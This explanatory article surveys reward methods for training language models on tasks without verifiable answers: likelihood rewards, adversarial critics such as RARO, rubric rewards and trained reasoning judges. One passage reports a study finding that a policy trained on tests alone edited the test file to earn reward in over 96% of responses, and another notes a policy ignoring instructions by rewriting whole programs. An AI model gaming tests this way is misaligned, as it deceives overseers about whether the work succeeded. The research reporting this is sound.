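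Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that only log-probability rewards work in every setting. The evidence for preferring them to the mean is fairly weak. On long answers, the mean's perplexity was never more than 0.03 worse. Its main weakness was on short answers, where its perplexity was worse than supervised fine-tuning's in three of four cases.

To find out why the reasoning got shorter, the team sampled 1,000 chains of thought for each of 100 questions. Among chains written for the same proof, longer ones tended to make the reference answer less probable, so training favored short chains from the start. On mathematics problems with short answers, the length dipped and then recovered, but on proofs and Alpaca it never recovered.

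Attempts to prevent this did not improve the results. Penalties for short reasoning, or for moving away from the starting model, kept the chains longer but made the reference answers less probable. The team also tried training the model first to write reference answers after its own reasoning. The chains settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the perplexity only matched that of supervised fine-tuning.

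More computing power may help. Tang and colleagues reported that JEPO eventually overtook supervised fine-tuning on long answers, after training for about ten times as long and with larger batches. Another possible explanation is that a long answer gives the model enough room to work things out as it writes. This seems plausible for proofs, which contain their own working.

For long answers, the experiment measured only the probability each model assigned to the reference text. Supervised fine-tuning directly optimizes this probability, so the results don't show which model writes better proofs or more helpful replies.

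### Allowing other wordings and crediting useful steps

DARL adds a small bonus to RLPR's reward to make the policy less dependent on one wording. It calculates the mean token probability of both the reference answer and the policy's own answer, after the same reasoning. If the policy's answer is slightly less probable than the reference, the reward is

0.99 × (reference score) + 0.01 × (reference score − own score)

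The bonus applies only if the gap is at most a tenth of the reference score. With a reference score of 0.80, the policy's answer can score as low as 0.72 and still earn the bonus. The permitted gap grows with the policy's confidence in the reference answer, so the policy has to learn that answer before it can earn the bonus for a different one. The formula does not check that the two answers mean the same thing, and a contradictory answer could have a similar mean probability.

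On six reasoning benchmarks, DARL raised Qwen2.5 7B's average from RLPR's 50.0 to 51.3, with most of the gain coming from the AIME mathematics competition. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average rose by only 0.1. The effect on writing was larger. On WritingBench, where a 7B critic model scores the texts, Llama scored 66.3 before training, 53.5 after RLPR and 71.6 after DARL. The drop after RLPR supports the argument of Huang, Lin and colleagues that RLPR ties the policy too closely to the reference answers.

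*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) addresses a different problem: a single reward for the whole response cannot show which steps helped. The method starts with the log-probability reward and adjusts it for each token in the reasoning. The adjustment compares the token's probability under the policy when it is given the reference answer with its probability under a fixed copy of the starting model without the answer. Tokens that become relatively more likely when the answer is given get more credit.

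The adjustment can change a token's advantage by at most 10%. For a response with an advantage of +1.73, each token gets between +1.56 and +1.90. On general knowledge tests, the log-probability reward alone gave an average of 36.4%. Adding the adjustment without limits reduced this to 34.3%, while adding it with limits raised it to 37.0%. On mathematics and science tests, the average rose from 31.5% to 34.0%, although more than half of this gain came from one small set of competition problems. All of these tests have short answers that a program can check, so they do not show whether the method would keep a model reasoning when the answers are long.

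### Learning from expert answers with a trained critic

A likelihood reward measures how probable an expert's exact words are. Another approach trains a critic to tell expert answers from the policy's answers, and rewards the policy when the critic classifies its answers as an expert's. The critic keeps training as the policy improves. This approach needs only examples of good answers, and a good answer does not have to match a particular example word for word.

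Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, call their version RARO. One language model plays both roles:

1. As the policy, it reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. As the critic, it receives the policy's answer and an expert's answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either picks the expert's or declares a tie.
3. The critic earns a reward for identifying the expert. The policy earns a reward when the critic picks its answer by mistake. Both earn a partial reward for a tie.

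Without the tie option, the critic would have to guess at random when the policy is very good, which would make the policy's rewards random too. The critic also trains on answers from earlier in the run so that it can still detect old mistakes.

The team tested RARO on mathematics problems from DeepMath, on poetry, and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the policy combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-5 graded the poems and compared them with poems by experts. The Countdown results in the table are for a 1.5B model, and the other results are for a 7B model.

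| Training | Countdown accuracy (%) | DeepMath accuracy (%) | Poetry score (0–100) | Wins against expert poems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 54.0 | 1.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7 | 42.3 | 65.4 | 5.9 |
| Likelihood reward | 2.2 | 49.3 | 55.4 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 77.3 | 25.0 |
| Rule-based verifier | 57.7 | 66.2 | – | – |

Rewarding the likelihood of the expert's answer, measured by log-probability or perplexity, hardly improved the poems and did worse than supervised fine-tuning. This result is less favorable than the parity Kwiatkowski and colleagues found, and it comes from judging the texts themselves rather than the probability of a reference. A related reward for fiction uses the likelihood of a book's next chapter.

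RARO scored close to the verifier on Countdown but almost 9 points below it on DeepMath, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it. Its poems improved greatly according to GPT-5, but no human readers judged them.

The critic's design made a large difference. In Cai and colleagues' tests on DeepMath, a 1.5B model reached 41.3% with the full method, 36.9% when the critic saw one answer at a time, and 35.9% when the critic did not reason first. Supervised fine-tuning reached 35.7%, so each simplification removed most of the method's advantage.

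A critic can also learn from an expert's reasoning. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a critic trained only to tell expert reasoning from the policy's tends to learn differences in style. They therefore count the policy's reasoning as good if it reaches the expert's answer, and use expert reasoning with deliberately added errors as bad examples. The best version of the critic beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. With Qwen2.5 7B on school mathematics, accuracy was 85.8% when the critic scored only the end of the reasoning, 70.1% with supervised fine-tuning and 38.4% when the critic scored every token. The method is limited to questions where final answers can be compared.

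Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use a critic alongside a verifier. Their reward is

reward = (1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0) × (critic's probability that a human wrote it)

A wrong answer gets no reward, even if it looks like a human's. In one experiment, the policy learned to repair faulty Python programs, using 22,000 human repairs as examples. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about the same as with tests alone. But the policy trained on tests alone tended to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to, while the policy trained with the critic made small changes, as human programmers do.

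No program could check the stories, so a story passed if Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite preferred it to a human-written one. The policy's win rate against human stories, as judged by GPT-5.5, rose from 2% to 22%. Training on Gemini's preference alone gave a slightly higher win rate but much less variety. More than half of the stories from that training had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human stories. The critic read summaries of plot, style and tone, because a critic that read the full stories relied heavily on their length.

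The critic also discouraged cheating. In a version of Countdown where the policy could earn the reward by editing the test file, training on the tests alone led to cheating in more than 96% of responses. With the critic, the rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. About 10% of the example solutions contained the same cheat. The critic could still penalize the cheat once it became more common in the policy's answers than in the examples, but would have had little basis for doing so if most of the examples had contained it.

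When Damani and colleagues removed the check and used only the critic, accuracy on the programming task did not improve. RARO's critic did improve accuracy without a verifier, but it reasoned before deciding and could compare the model's answer with an expert's. The programming critic was given one repair at a time and output a probability without reasoning first. Small edits are easy to recognize this way, but checking whether a program works usually requires following its logic or running it.

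## Grading against written criteria: rubric rewards

A rubric lists what makes an answer good, while a reference answer only gives an example of one. A judge can check any new answer against the list. For the tenant whose landlord kept the deposit, the criterion "mentions the deadline for disputing the deduction" applies equally to a short reply, a long letter and a set of steps.

### Why criteria may be easier to judge than overall quality

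A judge that rates an answer from 1 to 10 has to decide which qualities matter for the question, how well the answer does on each, and how to weigh them. A rubric settles most of this in advance, and the judge answers a series of yes-or-no questions.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a prompt asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" One response was a correct translation and the other was a jumble of several languages. A judge that rated each response as a whole gave both 100 out of 100. When the judge instead scored whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate, the correct translation got 95.2 and the jumble got 0.

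Marks on separate criteria also contain more information than a preference. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that developers can use the marks to tell which of two answers scores higher. A preference alone doesn't show which criteria either answer met.

The approach also relies on judging being easier than writing. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having two small models choose the best of several stories they had written. GPT-5.2, an independent judge, preferred the chosen stories to single attempts more than half the time, and the advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from.

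Judges still make mistakes on single criteria. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, measured how well models agreed with people on 940 criteria. Cohen's kappa was 0.58 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.74 to 0.80 for models with 30 billion or more. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, found that judges were less accurate on expert science prompts, with an average score of 0.768, than on general prompts, with an average of 0.811, where 0.5 is chance.

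A rubric also moves part of the difficulty from grading to writing the criteria. Someone has to know that a deposit dispute has a deadline before a judge can check whether an answer mentions it. *Rubricon* (2026) compared automatically written rubrics with human ones on four benchmarks. The best method's average correlation with the human rubrics was only 0.428.

### Turning criteria into a reward

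The usual formula is

reward = (weights of the criteria met + weights of the pitfalls avoided) ÷ total weight

A pitfall is a mistake that the answer should avoid. Developers often write its weight as a negative number, but this formula uses its size. A rubric for the tenant's question might be:

- States the correct rule on ordinary wear for where the tenant lives (5)
- Mentions the deadline for disputing the deduction (3)
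- Uses plain language (1)
- Pitfall: tells the tenant to stop paying rent (−2)

The total weight is 5 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 11. Suppose a reply meets the first and third criteria but leaves out the deadline. It scores 6/11, or about 0.55, if it tells the tenant to stop paying rent, and 8/11, or about 0.73, if it doesn't.

Rezaei and colleagues subtract pitfalls instead and divide by the positive weights only, so the same two replies score 4/9 and 6/9. Both formulas lead to the same GRPO update because, for any one prompt, one score is a fixed multiple of the other plus a constant, and GRPO's normalization removes both the scaling factor and the constant. The choice can matter for methods that normalize over a whole batch of prompts.

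Adding up weights also lets strengths cancel out serious faults. A reply that gets the law wrong, but mentions the deadline, uses plain language and avoids the pitfall, scores (3 + 1 + 2)/11 = 6/11, the same as the reply that gets the law right but tells the tenant to stop paying rent. Few lawyers would choose these trade-offs deliberately, but any set of weights implies some of them.

Developers can give the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall rating, which is called implicit aggregation. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion and a formula combines the results. Implicit aggregation lets the judge treat a single fault as decisive, but it makes the reward harder to explain.

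### The experiments in *Rubrics as Rewards*

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, compared the two methods on about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the science rubrics, both from the question and a reference answer. The models were instructed to write criteria that a judge could apply without outside knowledge, and to label each one essential, important, optional or pitfall. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average.

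One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. The essential criteria are the formula and initial dose from the reference answer, and an important criterion is an explanation of why doctors correct the acidosis gradually. In a science example, the reference answer is a single sentence saying that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. Six of the seven criteria cover points that aren't in that sentence, so o3-mini had to supply them from its own knowledge. One of the six requires an explanation of "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers" copied from the question.

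The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared five rewards:

- a direct rating from 1 to 10, with no rubric or reference answer
- a rating from 1 to 10 against the reference answer
- four general criteria, such as conciseness, applied to every prompt
- a rubric for each prompt with explicit aggregation, using weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls
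- a rubric for each prompt with implicit aggregation

Implicit aggregation did best overall. Gunjal and colleagues report gains over the direct rating of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded with doctors' rubrics, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These are relative gains, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20 to 26.2, for example. Implicit aggregation did only slightly better than ratings against a reference answer, and the four general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

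A second experiment helps separate the effect of the criteria from that of the reference answers. The team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. All three rubric rewards in the table used implicit aggregation.

| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Direct rating | 23.9 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
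| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9 |

Giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points to the direct rating, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. The reference answer alone therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the rubric's advantage over the direct rating. A rubric written without a reference answer did about as well as simply comparing responses with a reference answer.

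The details of the rubric mattered less than expected. In a further test, the full rubric scored 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, but removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls did not help because models find it hard to predict which mistakes a policy will make. Inconsistent wording may be another reason. One published pitfall describes a mistake ("Does not mention the risks") and another describes avoiding one ("must not incorrectly assume"), so a "yes" from the judge can mean either that the response made the mistake or that it avoided it.

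Rubrics also made the choice of judge less important. With each of four judges, policies trained with rubrics scored higher than those trained with direct ratings. The gain was 4.7 points with the smallest judge, Qwen-7B, but only 0.1 with Qwen-14B.

The HealthBench results probably overstate the general improvement. The policy was both trained and evaluated on rubric scores, and in the main comparison GPT-4o-mini was the judge both times. GPQA-Diamond is better evidence because its multiple-choice questions have known answers, and the gain there was smaller.

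### Finding the criteria that matter

A model that sees only the prompt may write criteria that repeat the instructions or list general virtues such as clarity. Viswanathan and colleagues instead have four models of different sizes respond to each instruction. A larger model then writes a checklist of ways a response could fail and gives each item a weight from 0 to 100. The team made these checklists for 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with language models.

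They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a simpler method than the GRPO loop. The model wrote two responses to each prompt in advance, and the team trained it to prefer the higher-scoring one. On FollowBench, which contains requests with several constraints, the trained model met every constraint in 75.3% of cases, compared with 72.8% when the checklists came from the instruction alone and 71.4% before training.

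Checklists were the only method in the comparison that improved results on all five benchmarks, though they did not always give the largest gain. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares the policy's answers with those of another model, the policy won 36.2% of comparisons after training with checklists and 44.8% after training with Skywork, a preference reward model. Skywork was also better at predicting which answers people prefer, but training with it made the policy worse at FollowBench.

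Some criteria require facts that the model writing the rubric may lack. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the model first runs several rounds of searches for relevant facts, requirements and common mistakes, then turns the findings into criteria of equal weight. One criterion is that the response should not claim that standard attention, a calculation inside language models, takes time proportional to *n* log *n*.

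An 8B policy trained on 1,000 prompts with rubrics from GPT-5 scored 73.7 on ResearchQA, a test of research questions. This was 3.8 points above the best of the models it was compared with, which included DR Tulu, an 8B research model. But Li and colleagues list a published score of 74.3 for DR Tulu on the same benchmark, so differences in how the teams ran the test may matter as much as the rubrics.

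Mei and colleagues also let the policy write its own rubrics. The first round produced strong results on reasoning tests but weakened the policy on research tasks. Two more rounds recovered much of that loss. The policy did not need a stronger model to write its criteria, although its initial training used examples from a 32B model.

In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues give the judge background material that the policy never sees, so the judge can check facts without revealing them to the policy.

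### Telling the best answers apart

A rubric stops teaching the policy anything once every answer meets all its criteria, because the rewards are then equal. Li and colleagues designed RubricHub, a collection of about 110,000 prompts with rubrics, to keep the scores apart. They built each rubric in three steps:

1. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, write criteria after seeing an example response and a set of rules for good rubrics.
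2. A model merges the criteria and removes duplicates and conflicts.
3. A model studies two of the highest-scoring responses and adds criteria for what makes an excellent response exceptional.

For a programming task, the third step might take the basic check that the code is correct and add a check that it handles an unusual input efficiently. Medical and writing prompts have more than 30 criteria on average. Even a model with 235 billion parameters scored only about 0.6 out of 1.

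Each step helped. The table shows results for a 14B policy on HealthBench and LLMEval-Med, another medical test.

| How the rubrics were made | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| One model, simple prompt | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With an example response and rules | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| With several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With harder criteria added | 66.2 | 79.5 |

In another test, the team kept the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards* and replaced only the rubrics. The HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. This is stronger evidence for the new rubrics than a comparison of two finished models, which would also differ in their training questions.

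The final model, which was first trained on selected answers from GPT-5.1, scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above GPT-5's 67.2. On GPQA-Diamond, it scored 58.5, well below GPT-5's 85.7. Rubric training therefore brought a small model to GPT-5's level on a rubric-graded test without giving it comparable scientific ability.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) also aims its criteria at differences among the best answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) compared this method with others by using each to generate rubrics for 2,000 WildChat prompts, then training policies with those rubrics. For a 3B policy, *Chasing the Tail* was the strongest existing method. RubricArmor's own rubrics raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by a further 6.57% in relative terms.

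### Checking and combining the criteria

A program can check some criteria, such as a word limit or a required phrase, more reliably than a judge. Viswanathan and colleagues had a model write a short program wherever it was confident that code could check the criterion exactly, and averaged the program's result with the judge's score. On FollowBench, the policy trained with both scored 75.3%, compared with 73.8% for the judge alone and 73.6% for programs alone. But a program can miss problems that a judge detects, as in the Spanish example, where the program gave the jumbled text full marks.

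*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies the same division to models that work with both images and text. Its method, RLR³, sends each criterion to either a program or a trained judge. Its average results were better than RLVR's on three training datasets, and the program checks helped reduce false passes that a policy could exploit.

Repeated checking takes a lot of compute. Viswanathan and colleagues averaged 25 scores from the judge for each criterion, which took 92 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. Five scores took 40 hours and worked about as well on two of the three tests, but gave less consistent gains on FollowBench. Smaller judges need less compute but can weaken the training. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training with a 7B judge produced a HealthBench score of 60.3, compared with 66.2 for a 120B judge.

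Pitfalls were a problem here too. When Li and colleagues included them, the HealthBench score was 63.2, 3 points lower than with positive criteria alone. They attribute the drop to the judge's low accuracy in grading negative criteria. Together with the result from *Rubrics as Rewards*, this suggests that a pitfall should stay in the formula only if the judge can detect it reliably.

Rubicon, the system in Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, uses a veto for serious faults. For example, an answer that praises the user's question or its own quality gets zero reward, regardless of its other marks. A veto on telling the tenant to stop paying rent would reduce the earlier reply's score from 6/11 to 0. Rubicon can also reduce the extra reward for improving on a criterion that the answer already meets well, which steers training toward the policy's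 weaknesses.

The team built more than 10,000 rubrics with help from people and several models. They usually wrote the rubrics first, then selected or created prompts to suit them. This avoids prompts that the rubrics cannot grade well, but it also limits training to what the rubrics can measure.

With just over 5,000 training examples, Rubicon raised a 30B model's average on seven benchmarks from 65.3 to 70.5. More than a third of the total gain came from one benchmark, Judgemark. Scores fell from 63.0 to 60.4 on GPQA-Diamond and from 63.8 to 59.4 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Criteria for different tasks also conflicted. Training only on creativity and empathy lowered two instruction-following scores by about 6 points, so the team trained on instructions first and creative tasks later.

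This did not fully solve the problem. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tested the published Rubicon model and found that it beat its starting model on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, but did worse on IFEval and IFBench, which test whether a model follows precise instructions.

*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) groups criteria by the ability they test and gives the policy extra help with its weaker abilities. This improved performance on science questions by up to 7.43 points over the starting model.

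### Changing the criteria during training

A rubric written before training can miss faults and strengths that appear later. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with one criterion: the answer mentions that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an unnecessary remark about solubility still gets full marks. Their method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria as the policy changes:

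1. The current policy and an earlier version each write eight responses to a prompt.
2. o3-mini compares them in pairs and turns useful differences into new criteria, unless the rubric already covers them.
3. The model removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria for the next update.

The mathematical argument for this assumes that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric. The error in the policy's update is then limited by

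error ≤ √E[‖∇log π‖²] × (total weight of the missing criteria)

The first factor measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion lowers the limit, but the result doesn't cover incorrect criteria. In the limewater example, the paper treats "This reaction is specific to CO2" as a desirable addition. Sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on that remark would reward a false claim.

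The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on 1,500 general prompts. The length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' tendency to favor longer answers.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Arena-Hard win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Direct rating without a rubric | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Rubrics written by o3-mini | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 |
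| Rubrics written by people | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human rubrics plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Human rubrics plus criteria added during training | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Human rubrics raised the ordinary win rate by 16.4 points but left the length-controlled rate almost unchanged, so much of the gain probably came from longer answers. Criteria added during training raised both rates, but did no better than a fixed list of general criteria on the length-controlled rate. A second version, which compared the policy with the starting model, reached a length-controlled rate of 31.5%. The advantage was clearer on Arena-Hard.

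DR Tulu also updates its rubrics during training. According to *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), it includes newly discovered information in the policy's feedback. *Rubrics on Trial* revises the criteria before training begins, which is simpler but cannot account for behaviors the policy learns during training.

Motwani and colleagues introduce the criteria one at a time, adding a new one every 100 steps. A fixed copy of the starting model compares pairs of answers on each criterion, and an answer's reward for that criterion is the share of comparisons it wins. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones split the other half equally. With four criteria, the newest has a weight of 1/2 and the others have 1/6 each. The policy therefore gets a strong signal about the new criterion but still loses reward if its answers get worse on the old ones.

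On FictionBench, a short-story test judged by GPT-5.2, a 4B policy trained this way won 73.9% of comparisons with its starting model. A policy trained with a fixed rubric and absolute scores won 57.5%, and its progress stopped early. On a second writing benchmark, the difference was only 0.6 points. Human readers also preferred the first policy's stories to the starting model's, in 70.5% of comparisons.

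The method also improved HealthBench results by 14.6% over the starting model, a larger gain than training with rubrics written for each prompt produced. This challenges the finding in *Rubrics as Rewards* that general criteria work poorly, because the new method applies one sequence of criteria to all prompts. Comparing answers in pairs may explain part of the difference, since a judge can often tell which of two answers is clearer even when both would pass a yes-or-no check for clarity.

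## Training a judge that reasons before it scores

Most judges in the rubric experiments were general-purpose language models with no specific training in grading. Their mistakes limited what a policy could learn, so several research groups have trained the judge itself. They argue that judging is a reasoning task. To decide which of two replies gives better legal advice, a judge has to work out what the law says, look for errors and weigh one fault against another. Reinforcement learning already improves this kind of reasoning in mathematics. If it also improves judging, developers can train policies on any task that a judge can learn to grade, and that range should widen as judges get better.

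### One number or a written judgment

A preference reward model gives its score without reasoning first. Developers usually train it with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, *r*(A) and *r*(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Training reduces the following loss, averaged over many pairs:

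loss = −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

Suppose the model gives the preferred answer a score of 2 and the rejected answer a score of 1. The probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.31 and training would change the model more. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, because only the difference between the scores matters.

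A generative reward model writes out its reasoning and then scores the answers or names the better one. According to *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), this lets the judge spend more computation on a hard case and lets developers sample several judgments and combine them. Sampling does not help with a preference reward model because it nearly always gives the same answer the same score (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*).

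### How judging becomes a checkable task

The training is a form of RLVR in which the judge takes the place of the policy:

1. Developers collect pairs of answers and a label for each pair that records which answer is better.
2. The judge reads the prompt and both answers, writes its reasoning and gives a verdict.
3. A program compares the verdict with the label. A match earns 1, and a mismatch earns 0 or −1.
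4. GRPO makes the reasoning that led to correct verdicts more probable.

A program can calculate this reward even if the two answers are poems. The difficulty moves to the labels, which have to be right.

Whitehouse and colleagues, at Meta, created 22,000 labeled pairs of answers without asking people to compare them. In about 5,000 of the pairs, both answers are solutions to a mathematics problem, and only one reaches the known answer. The other 17,000 start from real requests in WildChat. A language model altered each request and answered the altered version, and that answer serves as the worse one in the pair. For example, if a user asks what to pack for Norway in January, the altered request might say July. A list with sandals and sunscreen may be excellent for July, but it doesn't answer the original request. A judge trained on such pairs learns to detect when an answer misses the request,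 but it gets less practice choosing between two answers that both meet it.

### Three judges from 2025

Liu and colleagues built DeepSeek-GRM, a 27B judge that writes principles for the prompt, then a critique, and then a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. In an early experiment on difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o was right 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with principles it wrote itself. Its accuracy rose to 77.8% when the team kept only principles that had led to correct judgments. To teach the judge to write more useful principles, the team fine-tuned it on sampled judgments, discarding wrong ones and cases that were too easy, and then used reinforcement learning to reward it for giving the best answer the highest score.

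In *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), the judge sorts prompts into two types. For a chat prompt, it writes a weighted rubric and explains the weights. For mathematics, code and other reasoning problems, it solves the problem before critiquing the answers. The judge was trained first on about 8,700 judgments with written reasoning from stronger models, then with reinforcement learning on preference pairs. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) places DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 in a trend toward judges that generate their own criteria.

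J1 has no fixed procedure of this kind. During training it learned to list criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck the responses.

The table shows the percentage of the time that several judges agreed with the labels. The first two columns give results on two parts of the PPE benchmark. One part contains people's choices between chatbot answers, and the other contains pairs in which one answer is known to be correct. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning.

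| Judge | People's choices | Correctness | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model, 27B | 68.3 | 66.7 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B, one judgment | 64.7 | 59.8 | 86.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B, best of 32 judgments combined | 67.2 | 63.2 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained as a judge | 65.9 | 65.7 | 85.4 |
| J1, trained from Llama 3.3 70B | 66.3 | 72.9 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, untrained as a judge | 68.0 | 76.5 | 90.6 |

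Liu and colleagues trained the preference reward model in the first row from the same starting model as DeepSeek-GRM, using all the data that suited it. The reward model beat DeepSeek-GRM on both parts of PPE, even when DeepSeek-GRM combined multiple judgments after another model filtered out the poor ones. DeepSeek-GRM did better on RewardBench and on RMB, another benchmark, where it scored 69.0 with a single judgment and the reward model scored 57.9.

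Reinforcement learning improved the large J1 judge's accuracy by 7.2 points when judging correctness but by only 0.4 points when predicting people's choices. The smaller 8B version gained 3.9 points on people's choices. People disagree with one another, which limits how accurately any judge can predict their choices. The argument that judging is reasoning is most convincing for answers that contain errors someone could point out.

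RM-R1 tests the effect of reasoning more cleanly. Chen and colleagues trained the same 32B model on the same data, once to reason before its verdict and once to give only the verdict. It averaged 81.2% on three benchmarks with reasoning and 77.4% without. Most of the difference came from RMB, while the RewardBench score improved by only half a point.

It is less clear whether longer reasoning helps. RM-R1 became more accurate as its token limit rose from 512 to 8,192. But Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, despite its long reasoning, did worse on a sample of RewardBench than a smaller judge that had completed only the first stage of their training. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) call the evidence mixed, and their software toolkit for grading with rubrics, *Autorubric*, lets users adjust the reasoning setting.

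Judges from 2026 score higher than J1. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 82.0% for one of them, RationaleRM, on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons on which J1 scored 60.0%. RationaleRM started from a newer model, so better training may explain only part of the gain.

### Scoring answers one at a time or in pairs

A judge can score each answer separately or compare two answers directly. Scoring a group of 16 answers separately takes 16 judgments, while comparing every pair takes 120. But separate scoring requires the judge to use its scale consistently. If two strong replies to the tenant both state the right rule and mention the deadline, a judge may give each 9 out of 10, and the difference between them then provides no training signal for the policy. A direct comparison can pick up that one reply gives the date and the other only says to act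 soon.

The Open Rubric System, from Alibaba, builds its rubric around such differences. The judge first lists how two answers differ in content, then writes weighted criteria for those differences. For each criterion it gives a mark from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to +2 (much better). A formula outside the judge combines the marks:

score = (sum of weight × mark) ÷ (sum of weights)

Suppose the first reply to the tenant is much clearer about the deadline (weight 3, mark +2) but slightly harder to read (weight 1, mark −1). Its score is (6 − 1) ÷ 4 = 1.25. During training, the system picks one answer from the group at random and compares the others with it, which avoids comparing every pair. This method comes from Writing-Zero, an earlier project on creative writing. Programs check requirements such as word limits and raise or lower the reward accordingly.

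The paired version averaged 89.4% on four benchmarks, compared with 86.1% for a version that scored answers separately. Skipping the list of differences reduced the average to 87.5%. Jia and colleagues also trained policies with three different rewards, keeping everything else the same. The policies averaged 68.4 over five tests with a preference reward model, 69.4 with separate rubric scores and 71.3 with paired ones. More than two-thirds of the gain over the preference reward model came from Judgemark, which tests how well a model grades writing. The score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, fell by a point.

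When a judge compares two answers, its verdict can depend on which one comes first. Whitehouse and colleagues used the same pairs to train two versions of J1, one that compares answers and one that scores each answer separately. The single-answer version was rewarded when it gave the better answer the higher score. They then counted a paired verdict as correct only if the judge was right in both orders. On PPE's correctness questions, the 8B paired judge scored 39.1% and the 8B single-answer judge scored 53.8%. Swapping the order changed the paired judge's verdict in 36.8% of cases, while the single-answer judge gave both answers equal scores in 9.4%. Rewarding the paired judge for being right in both orders raised its result to 43.9%, still well below the single-answer version.

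With 70B judges the gap was smaller, at 61.2% against 65.0%, and on JudgeBench the two versions tied. Pairing may therefore work best when the judge is strong enough that the order of the answers has little effect on it. The Open Rubric System used a 235B judge and, on the benchmarks, accepted a preference only if both orders gave the same result. During policy training, the judge ran on 128 high-end GPUs, and grading took 45% of the time in each step, longer than generating the answers.

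The Open Rubric System is also evidence against the idea that judges need special training, because its judge is an unmodified language model. With Qwen3-8B, it averaged 82.6%, compared with 77.6% for a preference reward model trained from the same model on 26 million preference pairs. But Jia and colleagues did have to train a second model to edit the general instructions for writing rubrics, and they tested each edit on about 2,000 pairs with human labels. The edits raised accuracy on RewardBench v2 from 85.4% to 90.7%.

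### A grader for mathematical proofs

A judge rewarded only for its verdict can reach the correct one through faulty reasoning. In one example from Chen and colleagues, two chatbots list the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. RM-R1 gives accuracy the largest weight and picks the expected answer, partly because the other answer includes vision loss, which RM-R1 labels untypical. Vision loss is a recognized complication of the disease, but the training reward would not penalize this mistake.

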